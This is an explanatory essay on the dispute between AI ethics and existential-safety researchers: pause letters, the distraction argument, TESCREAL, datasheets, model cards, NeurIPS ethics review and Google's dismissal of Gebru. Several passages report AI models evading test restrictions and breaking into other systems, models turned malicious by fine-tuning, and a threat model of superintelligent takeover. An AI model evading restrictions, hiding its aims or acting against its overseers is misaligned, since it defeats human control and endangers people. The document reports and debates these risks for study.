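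High correlations don't show that a safety method is useless. Researchers can apply the method to one copy of a model and compare that copy with an untreated one, so that general ability stays about the same. Several of the studies of emergent misalignment make this kind of comparison, and Domingues and colleagues also measured ability separately. Comparisons between a company's old and new models are much weaker evidence, and they are the easiest for the company to advertise.

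### Whether employment biases researchers' judgment

People whose careers depend on frontier AI may find arguments for building it too convincing. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its work might have biased its expectation of rapid progress. *The Checklist* gives commercial reasons as well as safety reasons. Bowman wanted Anthropic to be able to release human-level systems widely and fairly soon, partly so that others could benefit and partly to keep the company viable as a business.

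A biased group can form even if nobody is swayed by money. One LessWrong commenter imagined researchers whose estimates of how hard safety is differ at random. Those who are too optimistic will be the most willing to accept faster progress in exchange for better research. They are therefore the ones who will join or start frontier labs, where their colleagues will tend to share their mistake.

Researchers who have left labs disagree about what to do next. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, so he objected to how OpenAI behaved, not to working on frontier models. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. He refused to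 sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back such shares.

Kokotajlo's case shows how much money can be at stake for an employee who speaks out, but it doesn't show that those who stay are wrong. The decision to work at a lab depends heavily on an employee's estimates of how soon a rival would have built the same model and how likely a disaster is. Outsiders can't check those estimates by repeating an experiment, as they can with a claim about emergent misalignment.

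## Calls to stop scaling and the charge of distraction

Many existential-safety researchers reject the case for working on frontier models and want everyone to stop building more capable ones. Their demands of companies are therefore close to those of the ethics researchers who oppose scale. But when a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks called for a pause in 2023, Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors denounced the call. The two communities still disagree about whether warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does.

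### The safety case against more scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the bluntest case for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't design a model's aims. They set up a training process that adjusts billions of parameters, and nobody can read those parameters well enough to tell what the model is aiming at.
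2. Training rewards good behavior, which many different aims can produce. Evolution favored people who liked sugary food because it kept them alive, and their descendants drink diet soda, which has the taste without the calories.
3. A system far more capable than people could pursue its aims against their wishes, and almost any aim would put it in competition with them for energy and materials.
4. Researchers can't solve the problem by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious failure.

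People who call for a stop to scaling conclude that no known method would make an AI system safe if it were powerful enough to threaten human survival. They consider greater scale more dangerous because any larger training run might produce such a system, and nobody knows how large is too large. They are worried about training compute and the capabilities it produces, which is a separate problem from biased training data.

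More hopeful researchers doubt that training leaves a model's aims so far from what its developers wanted. They also expect weaker systems to fail first, in ways that people can survive and study. The experiments on emergent misalignment give each side some support. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code made it behave maliciously in ways nobody had asked for, but the change was easy to see and apparently easy to undo. That may not be true of a system capable of hiding its aims.

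In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, with no exception for armies. He wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rule. The book suggests international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024. An H100 costs up to $40,000, so eight would cost up to $320,000, a threshold low enough to affect many university labs.

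Yudkowsky also wanted governments to lower the ceiling on training compute as algorithms improved, and later events support this. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a fixed limit at that level would have allowed them.

David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded and runs the nonprofit Evitable, makes a simpler case for moratoriums. In August 2026, after AI companies reported that their models had evaded test restrictions and broken into other systems, he said this was to be expected because techniques for controlling AI were so primitive. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026).

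### The pause letter, the reply and the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be dangerous. Four of the paper's authors published a reply on March 31. In October 2025 the institute organized a shorter statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks.

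| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Reply, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Labs should stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and governments should step in if they don't | Companies should have to disclose training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for their products | A ban on developing superintelligence |
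| Use or end of the ban | Labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules during the pause | No pause requested | The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it |
| Grounds | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control to nonhuman minds | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media, concentrated power | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security, possible extinction |
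| Signers | Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among many others | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, among many others |
| Did not sign | Yudkowsky; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | | The heads of the same three labs |

The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They attributed the harm to the companies that deploy automated systems, according to the summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender added on Twitter that the risks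 in their paper had never been about "too powerful AI".

These critics of scale asked for no limit on it. Under their proposals, a company that disclosed its data and took responsibility for its products could have kept building larger models. In the reply, they described the race toward larger models as a series of choices made for profit, and they did not want the debate reduced to its speed.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said the letter left unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the model's parameter count or training compute, so outsiders could not have used either as a limit, and a limit on ability would have required agreed tests.

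Others suspected the signers' motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that a pause would mainly have stopped OpenAI while its rivals caught up, and that many signers worked for organizations that would benefit. Musk is the best example, since he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and that several early signatures were fake, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's. These details damaged the letter's credibility, but they don't apply to every signer. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

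In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning that called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers. The warning required nothing of the companies, because it proposed no limit on what they could build. None of the leading labs paused that year. Anthropic later promised to pause under certain conditions, then dropped the promise.

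The 2025 statement fits current AI better than the pause letter does because it concerns ability, which better algorithms can raise without more compute. But a ban on superintelligence is harder to enforce than a limit on hardware, because inspectors can count chips but nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before it is trained.

### The distraction argument

The charge of distraction is that public attention, lawmakers' time and research money are limited, so the more of them speculative disasters take up, the less is left for people whom AI harms now. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* lists surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among the problems that might receive less. Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* study, made a similar point about money and legislation in 2023.

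Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added two objections that don't assume that attention is limited. It argued that describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages an international race, as the AI Now Institute also argues, and lets a small, uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

Some critics describe the distraction as deliberate. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies were directing attention away from environmental damage and exploited labor, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Showing that companies intend to distract people requires different evidence from showing that their warnings have that effect, since either could be true without the other.

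Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, replies that the two fields are not really competing for a fixed pool of attention and resources. He thinks that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that both fields should oppose the accelerationists, who want faster AI development. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* likewise argues that concern about one danger from AI usually goes with concern about others.

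The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present and existential harms are separate. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's institutions until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Work on present harms would then also reduce existential risk. Her argument gives less support to Yudkowsky's priorities, because repairing institutions would not control a superintelligence.

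The same companies are also responsible for both kinds of harm. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) counts extreme labor-market disruption and security dangers among AI's existential risks, and argues that managing them requires confronting the industry's concentrated power. A company racing to release a model has less time to document its data or test for bias, and less time to check the model for deceptive behavior.

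Even if warnings of extinction do divert some attention, that might be justified, depending on how likely the catastrophe is. The two communities disagree about that likelihood. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, relies on the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. One survey of machine-learning researchers found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That would be far too high to ignore, but such estimates are mostly informed guesses, and critics object to treating them as measurements.

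### An experiment with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the US, Study 2 had 1,500 each in the US and the UK, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the US.

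Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, all five concerned catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups only in topic. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

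Effects of the catastrophe headlines on average ratings:

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

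The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, in Study 1, about present harms as well. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3, whose result implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

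This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which frightening stories make the public forget about bias or misinformation. But the experiment tested the effect of five headlines, not years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Study 2 also asked about support for AI regulation, but public support doesn't determine which harms a law covers. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

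### Evidence from funding and legislation

Grants to ethics organizations grew in 2023, when warnings of extinction became prominent. The Ford Foundation's 2021 grant to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League averaged about $114,000 a year, and its August 2023 grant averaged about $443,000. For DAIR, the yearly average rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's present harms.

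These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, but they can't show what the groups would have received otherwise. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI issues generally, and foundations may have planned the August grants before the spring's warnings. Existential-safety groups also had rich donors of their own. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021. That year Ford and the MacArthur Foundation together awarded about $3.1 million to three ethics groups (the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People), most of it spread over several years.

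That gap is evidence of unequal resources, though not necessarily of diversion. Donors who fear extinction and foundations devoted to civil rights might never have funded each other's priorities, such as research on superintelligence or biased hiring software. The two communities are more likely to compete for government money and officials' time.

Evidence from policy for the charge of distraction is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". A few days later, the British government's AI Safety Summit held four roundtables on risk. Three covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth combined democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with such social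 harms. This division of labor is reasonable only if those bodies act. The bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 is better evidence for the critics, because it allowed a model to be blocked only for catastrophic risks.

### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru also objects to the ideas behind existential-safety research. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance humans, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Torres writes in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the same people kept appearing in several movements, so listing every connection became unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for example,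 helped found longtermism and shared office space with a leading effective-altruist organization.

The paper traces these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. It argues that the same ambition survives in plans for enhanced humans and a utopia built by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task. On this account, people who promise the utopia and people who fear extinction both picture a future in which AGI is enormously important, and both direct money and talent toward it.

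This history helps explain why rich donors cared about superintelligence long before chatbots existed. Jaan Tallinn, whom Gebru named in her November interview with Duran, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI after long careers in machine learning, and people can want to avoid a disaster that would kill people alive today without valuing distant generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite the belief that all AI safety researchers are committed longtermists as an example of oversimplification.

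The paper's engineering argument is stronger. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a defined purpose under defined conditions. A system meant to do everything for everyone has no defined purpose or conditions, so Gebru and Torres consider it impossible to test properly and recommend building tools with specific uses. Their argument resembles Krueger's complaint that nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely, although he starts from a fear of extinction, which they reject.

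### The dispute in late 2026

By September 2026, warnings about superintelligence had gained support from both the left and the right in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders had held a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had signed the superintelligence statement. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) complained in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that policymakers were adopting the industry's own story.

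Their reading list quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls the people who fear AI and the people who promote it "two sides of the same coin" because both expect AI to become autonomous and powerful. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) had already used the phrase in discussing the pause letter. The comparison fits Altman, who both builds AI and warns about it, but is less fair to Yudkowsky and Krueger, who think people can still choose to stop.

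Gebru repeated her criticism several times that autumn. The headline of her Wired interview quotes her as saying that the talk of doom is "meant to distract us". On September 30 she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the Alternative Nobel Prize. In comments published that day in Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026), she again argued that pursuing "this singular direction" of ever-larger models leaves little money for other ways of building AI, and warned that chatbots deceive people into seeing a superhuman mind behind the text. The next day, in the interview where she accused the companies of regulatory capture, she called the claims of existential risk overblown. That interview followed a White House ceremony where technology executives signed voluntary safety standards with Trump, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company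 CEOs* (2026).

The two sides interpret the same incidents differently. Krueger treats models that evade restrictions as an early sign of losing control. Bender and colleagues recommend an article that denies that OpenAI's models "escaped containment", and their book describes the evidence for the feared scenarios as thin or nonexistent. That judgment is hard to maintain now that companies have documented their own models evading restrictions, though the incidents fall far short of showing that AI will cause extinction. The ethics researchers are still right that a company is responsible for a model it built and connected to the internet, whatever the model's objective.

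Safety researchers who want a halt can answer the charge that their warnings are marketing for AI companies by pointing out that a ban on more capable models would destroy much of those companies' value. Executives who warn of extinction while continuing to build can't give this answer.

Bender's own remedy is refusal, and in August 2026 she described its aim as "firm 'AI' resistance". In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) argue that people who acknowledge the harms but defend responsible use hold an untenable position, because they end up defending the companies. Bender and Muldowney advise people to stop treating "AI" as a single technology. A researcher can use optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, without endorsing chatbots. They also ask people what need a chatbot meets and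 whether something else could meet it.

Their essay is weakest on what AI can do. It describes appeals to AI's scientific achievements as mostly based on media hype, which doesn't account for the theorems that language models have proved and computers have checked. But someone can accept that a chatbot works well and still refuse it because they think the pollution, exploited labor and concentrated power outweigh its benefits.

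If enough customers refused to use AI models, companies would have less money for larger models and use less electricity to run existing ones, but a company with patient investors could keep training. A halt on training more capable models would prevent this, but it would leave today's biased models in use and might let companies use the same electricity to serve more customers.

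## Review by documentation and ethics reviewers

Ethics researchers have also designed procedures for people who go on building AI. Developers answer standard questions about their datasets and models, and conferences send some papers to reviewers chosen for their knowledge of ethics. Most of these procedures are voluntary or advisory.

### Datasheets for datasets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for machine learning datasets, in the form of answers to a list of questions. A dataset's creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can spot problems early, and write their answers as they reach each stage.

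| Stage | Examples of what the creators answer |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did they make the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | What does it contain, and can anyone identify individuals from it? |
| Collection | Did the people in it consent, and what did the collectors earn? |
| Preprocessing | What did the creators remove, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | For which tasks should nobody use it? |
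| Distribution | Who will receive it, and under what license? |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors and tell users about them? |

A team that can't give a good answer to a datasheet's question about consent may change how it collects the data, and a developer who reads the finished datasheet may choose a different dataset. Nobody checks the answers, and Gebru and colleagues wrote that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They also opposed automating the work of filling in datasheets, because its main purpose for dataset creators is to make them think.

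The researchers tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had a section of their own, so the researchers spread them across the other stages. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

Datasheets work least well for the kind of data that large language models need. Someone who scrapes billions of web pages cannot ask the writers for consent and usually doesn't know who they are. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged this problem and noted that a datasheet could reveal trade secrets or expose an organization to legal risk. A company with a huge and legally doubtful dataset therefore has the strongest reason not to publish a datasheet, even though it has the most to document.

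### Model cards

A model card is a similar document for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page card with each model they release. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The card's nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended uses, factors that affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

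The results section must give separate figures for different groups of people, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a face classifier misclassifies 1% of 900 lighter-skinned people and 33% of 100 darker-skinned women. Its overall error rate is only 4.2%.

Cards should also cover combinations of groups. The paper's example is a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so separate figures for sex and race did not show how the company treated Black women.

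Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample model card for Perspective, a Google-affiliated program that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Perspective's first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better. Users had already noticed the fault, but a card published at release could have revealed it sooner.

A customer who reads a model's card can choose another model, and someone harmed by the model can use the card to seek a remedy. But the card doesn't determine whether the developer should release the model. The paper assumes that a careful review has already found that the likely benefits outweigh the likely risks. It also lets companies withhold details of proprietary training data. It acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator", so it recommends outside audits as well.

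Model cards suit programs with a narrow purpose. The developer of a smile detector can list the conditions that matter, such as lighting, age and skin type. A chatbot may write legal letters and give medical advice, so its developer can't test every use on every group. Scaling labs now publish much longer system cards.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers proposing these two kinds of document have more than 2,000 citations each, and that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards on that site, found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, which matter most to ethics researchers. The study also found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads,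 which gives developers a practical reason to write them.

### Questions to ask before building a model

A model card comes at the end of development, when a company has already spent its money. In "Stochastic Parrots", Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted researchers to think about harm before they started building a dataset or model. Besides setting a budget for documentation, a team would consider:

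- how much energy and money the project will take, and whether another approach could meet the same need
- who will use the system, and who might suffer from its mistakes without ever using it
- how the project might fail, using a "pre-mortem" in which team members imagine that it has failed and work backward to the causes

The paper recommends value sensitive design, a set of methods for finding out what affected people care about and designing a system accordingly. One method is to consult a panel of people with direct experience of the problem. The authors wanted this done early because researchers committed to an idea are less likely to abandon it when they learn of possible harm.

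"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" illustrates the questions with speech recognition. Language models had improved automatic captions, and better captions could help Deaf people. The paper recommends looking first for other ways to improve captions, since the largest models were too slow for live speech. If a large model proved necessary, its developers should limit its other harms, for example by watermarking its text so that people can detect it.

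The answers could therefore lead a team to change or drop a project, but the team itself would decide. A company whose business plan depends on larger models is unlikely to conclude that it doesn't need them.

### The ethics process at NeurIPS in 2020

Conferences have more power because researchers need publications for their careers. In 2018 a group led by the computer scientist Brent Hecht proposed using peer review to make researchers discuss their work's possible harms as well as its benefits. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted the idea in 2020.

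Two papers at the previous year's conference had drawn particular criticism. One described a program that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known ethics researcher called it transphobic. The other predicted whether a news photograph came from a left- or right-leaning publication, and included a method for altering politicians' faces to look more left-wing or right-wing. Critics thought both papers made doubtful assumptions about people.

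The 2020 procedure had four steps:

1. Authors added a statement on their work's broader impact, which didn't count toward the page limit. Authors of very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply.
2. The technical reviewers, or the area chair supervising them, flagged any paper that raised ethical concerns.
3. If a flagged paper was likely to be accepted on its scientific merits, ethics reviewers examined it. The organizers found these reviewers by asking senior members of the fairness community, and ethics teams at companies, for recommendations.
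4. The organizers took the ethics reviewers' opinion into account in accepting or rejecting the paper. A poor impact statement was not grounds for rejection, but a good one could help a paper that raised concerns.

About 90% of papers included an impact statement, and these averaged seven sentences. Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers, and NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year.

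Many researchers disliked writing the statements. Some felt unqualified to predict the effects of their work, and others saw the task as one more burden. Authors also had a reason to keep their statements bland, because a controversial remark might annoy a reviewer and get the paper rejected.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible harms. It also began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if its science was weak.

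### Reflection and control

The process has done much more to make researchers discuss harm than to stop dangerous technology from spreading. This was largely intentional. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) described ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". That year, eight papers had to meet ethical conditions before acceptance, and all eight did.

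One of the eight described a program that could identify chess players from their style of play. The organizers worried that similar methods could identify people from other behavior, such as their writing. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study the danger in a harmless setting like chess, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. Another paper, on steering the output of language models, contained overly optimistic claims about fighting misinformation, and its authors replaced them with a reviewer's more cautious wording, copied almost exactly. Neither change limited what the published method could do.

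GPT-3 is the clearest case for anyone worried about scale. OpenAI had delayed publishing its paper on the model because it feared speeding up AI development. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020 and gave it a Best Paper award. Rejecting it would have achieved little by then, because the paper had been online since May.

Conference review is badly suited to controlling such technology. Most papers add a small technique to a large field, so authors and reviewers cannot trace a particular harm to a particular paper. In a submission to ICLR, another major conference, the authors warned that artificial general intelligence might escape human control. When a reviewer asked them to address the implications of their own paper more specifically, they removed the warning and wrote that they could foresee no negative effects. A conference could try to slow progress by rejecting the papers that advance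 AI most, but those are often the papers its members most admire.

Ethics reviewers changed more than wording. According to Bengio and colleagues, they sometimes asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing code. They also objected when researchers published an attack on a working system without properly warning its operator. These are real controls on conduct, but they apply mainly to risks that authors can reduce themselves.

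It is harder to tell whether researchers learned much. Someone who rewrites a paragraph to get a paper accepted may not choose the next project any differently. Authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews in 2021, though some said the feedback had helped them. Better evidence would come from comparing the later work of researchers who went through ethics review with that of similar researchers who did not.

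### Papers flagged since 2021

NeurIPS submissions have more than doubled since the process began, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The share of papers flagged has also risen, though not every year.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 |
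| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | – | 641 |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. NeurIPS (2023) gives the 2023 figures and the 2022 totals, and a fact sheet, NeurIPS (2024), gives the 2024 figures. The next fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025), gives the number of ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers.

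The number of flagged papers is a poor measure of how many have ethical problems, because reviewers disagree about what to flag. In 2021 the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers examined the same paper, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether it had an ethical issue.

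False alarms were common in 2022 too. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track. The conference later revised the number of flagged papers to 362. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers without giving a reason. The organizers also searched submissions for words such as "surveillance" to find papers the reviewers had missed.

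Flags for discrimination and bias in the main track rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023. Some of that increase probably came from the form, which began requiring reviewers to name at least one area of concern. The other areas include privacy, legal compliance, research practice and harmful applications. None specifically covers losing control of an AI system, although reviewers could raise that under harmful applications.

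Rejection on ethical grounds is rare. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds and one datasets-track paper partly on ethical grounds, compared with nearly 7,000 on scientific grounds. In 2022 the ethics chairs considered the concerns about four dataset papers serious enough to recommend either rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to others. The annual summaries for 2023 to 2025 give no count of rejections on ethical grounds.

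Ethics reviewers at other conferences recommend rejection just as rarely. *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), from ACL, the main association for research on language technology, records 391 flagged papers. ACL's ethics committee found that 75 of them needed a full review and recommended rejecting four.

The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes their role as advisory. Each reviews up to five papers and suggests how authors could reduce harm, but only the main program committee can accept or reject a paper. The committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the conference's code of ethics. Authors whose papers were rejected for this reason in the past received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

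Ethics review has also increased the demand for documentation. Dataset papers have often had problems with consent, privacy or scraped data, and in 2022 ethics reviewers frequently asked for better datasheets. NeurIPS now requires dataset submissions to include standard, machine-readable information about responsible use. This makes documentation easier to check and compare, but also closer to the form-filling that Gebru's team hoped to avoid.

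### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an inspiration, according to Luccioni and colleagues. A company has a conflict of interest when it internally reviews research that criticizes its products, as happened at Google in 2020.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In October 2020, they and three Google colleagues submitted "Stochastic Parrots" to FAccT with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington. Google was building large language models and using them in its search engine. It required employees to get internal approval before publishing, and it had approved the paper. But in November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove all the Google authors' names.

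Gebru asked who had criticized the paper and what they had said. She offered to take her name off it if Google explained how it had reviewed the work and made the process more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group for women and their allies at Google's AI lab, complaining about her treatment and the company's record on diversity. On December 2 a manager told her that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

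Gebru says that Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. Sánchez García and Gasser write in *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in Science for the People, that Google fired her for refusing to remove her name. This account omits her conditional offer to leave. "Resigned" is also misleading, because she had proposed to agree on a date later and Google ended her employment at once.

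Dean said Google objected to the paper because the authors had shared it a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and because they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule, and that internal reviewers normally checked papers for confidential information, not for missing citations.

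The complaint about efficiency had some merit, because the paper repeated the 284-tonne emissions estimate that Dean and other Google researchers later corrected. But a reviewer who knew of the error could have asked the authors to fix it, as reviewers routinely do, rather than withdraw the paper. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's departure.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and according to its acknowledgments, an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove their names.

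The dispute also drew attention to a wider Google policy. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying topics such as face analysis or classifying people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. One manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

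Such a request has nothing to do with whether a paper is accurate. It makes it more plausible that managers objected to "Stochastic Parrots" to protect Google's business, but it doesn't prove it. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Google never published the internal reviews or named the reviewers.

A company has legitimate reasons to review its employees' papers, such as protecting users' data and trade secrets. But when it also judges whether criticism of its own products is good enough to publish, a sound scientific objection and a commercial one can look the same, even to the authors. Google's objections would have been easier to trust if it had identified the reviewers, given the authors written criticism and let someone outside the product's chain of command decide.

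Google had tolerated other kinds of ethics research. Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues had developed model cards there, and the company had adopted them. A model card documents a product that the company has already decided to release. "Stochastic Parrots" was a much greater threat to Google's plans because it questioned whether companies should build such products at all.

### Transparency scores and European law

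Voluntary documentation has not made the largest models transparent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and rose to 58 in May 2024. In the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, it fell to about 40.

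The researchers had changed some of the indicators and companies by then, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Scores differed widely between companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release. Outsiders need some of this information to test ethics researchers' claims about scale.

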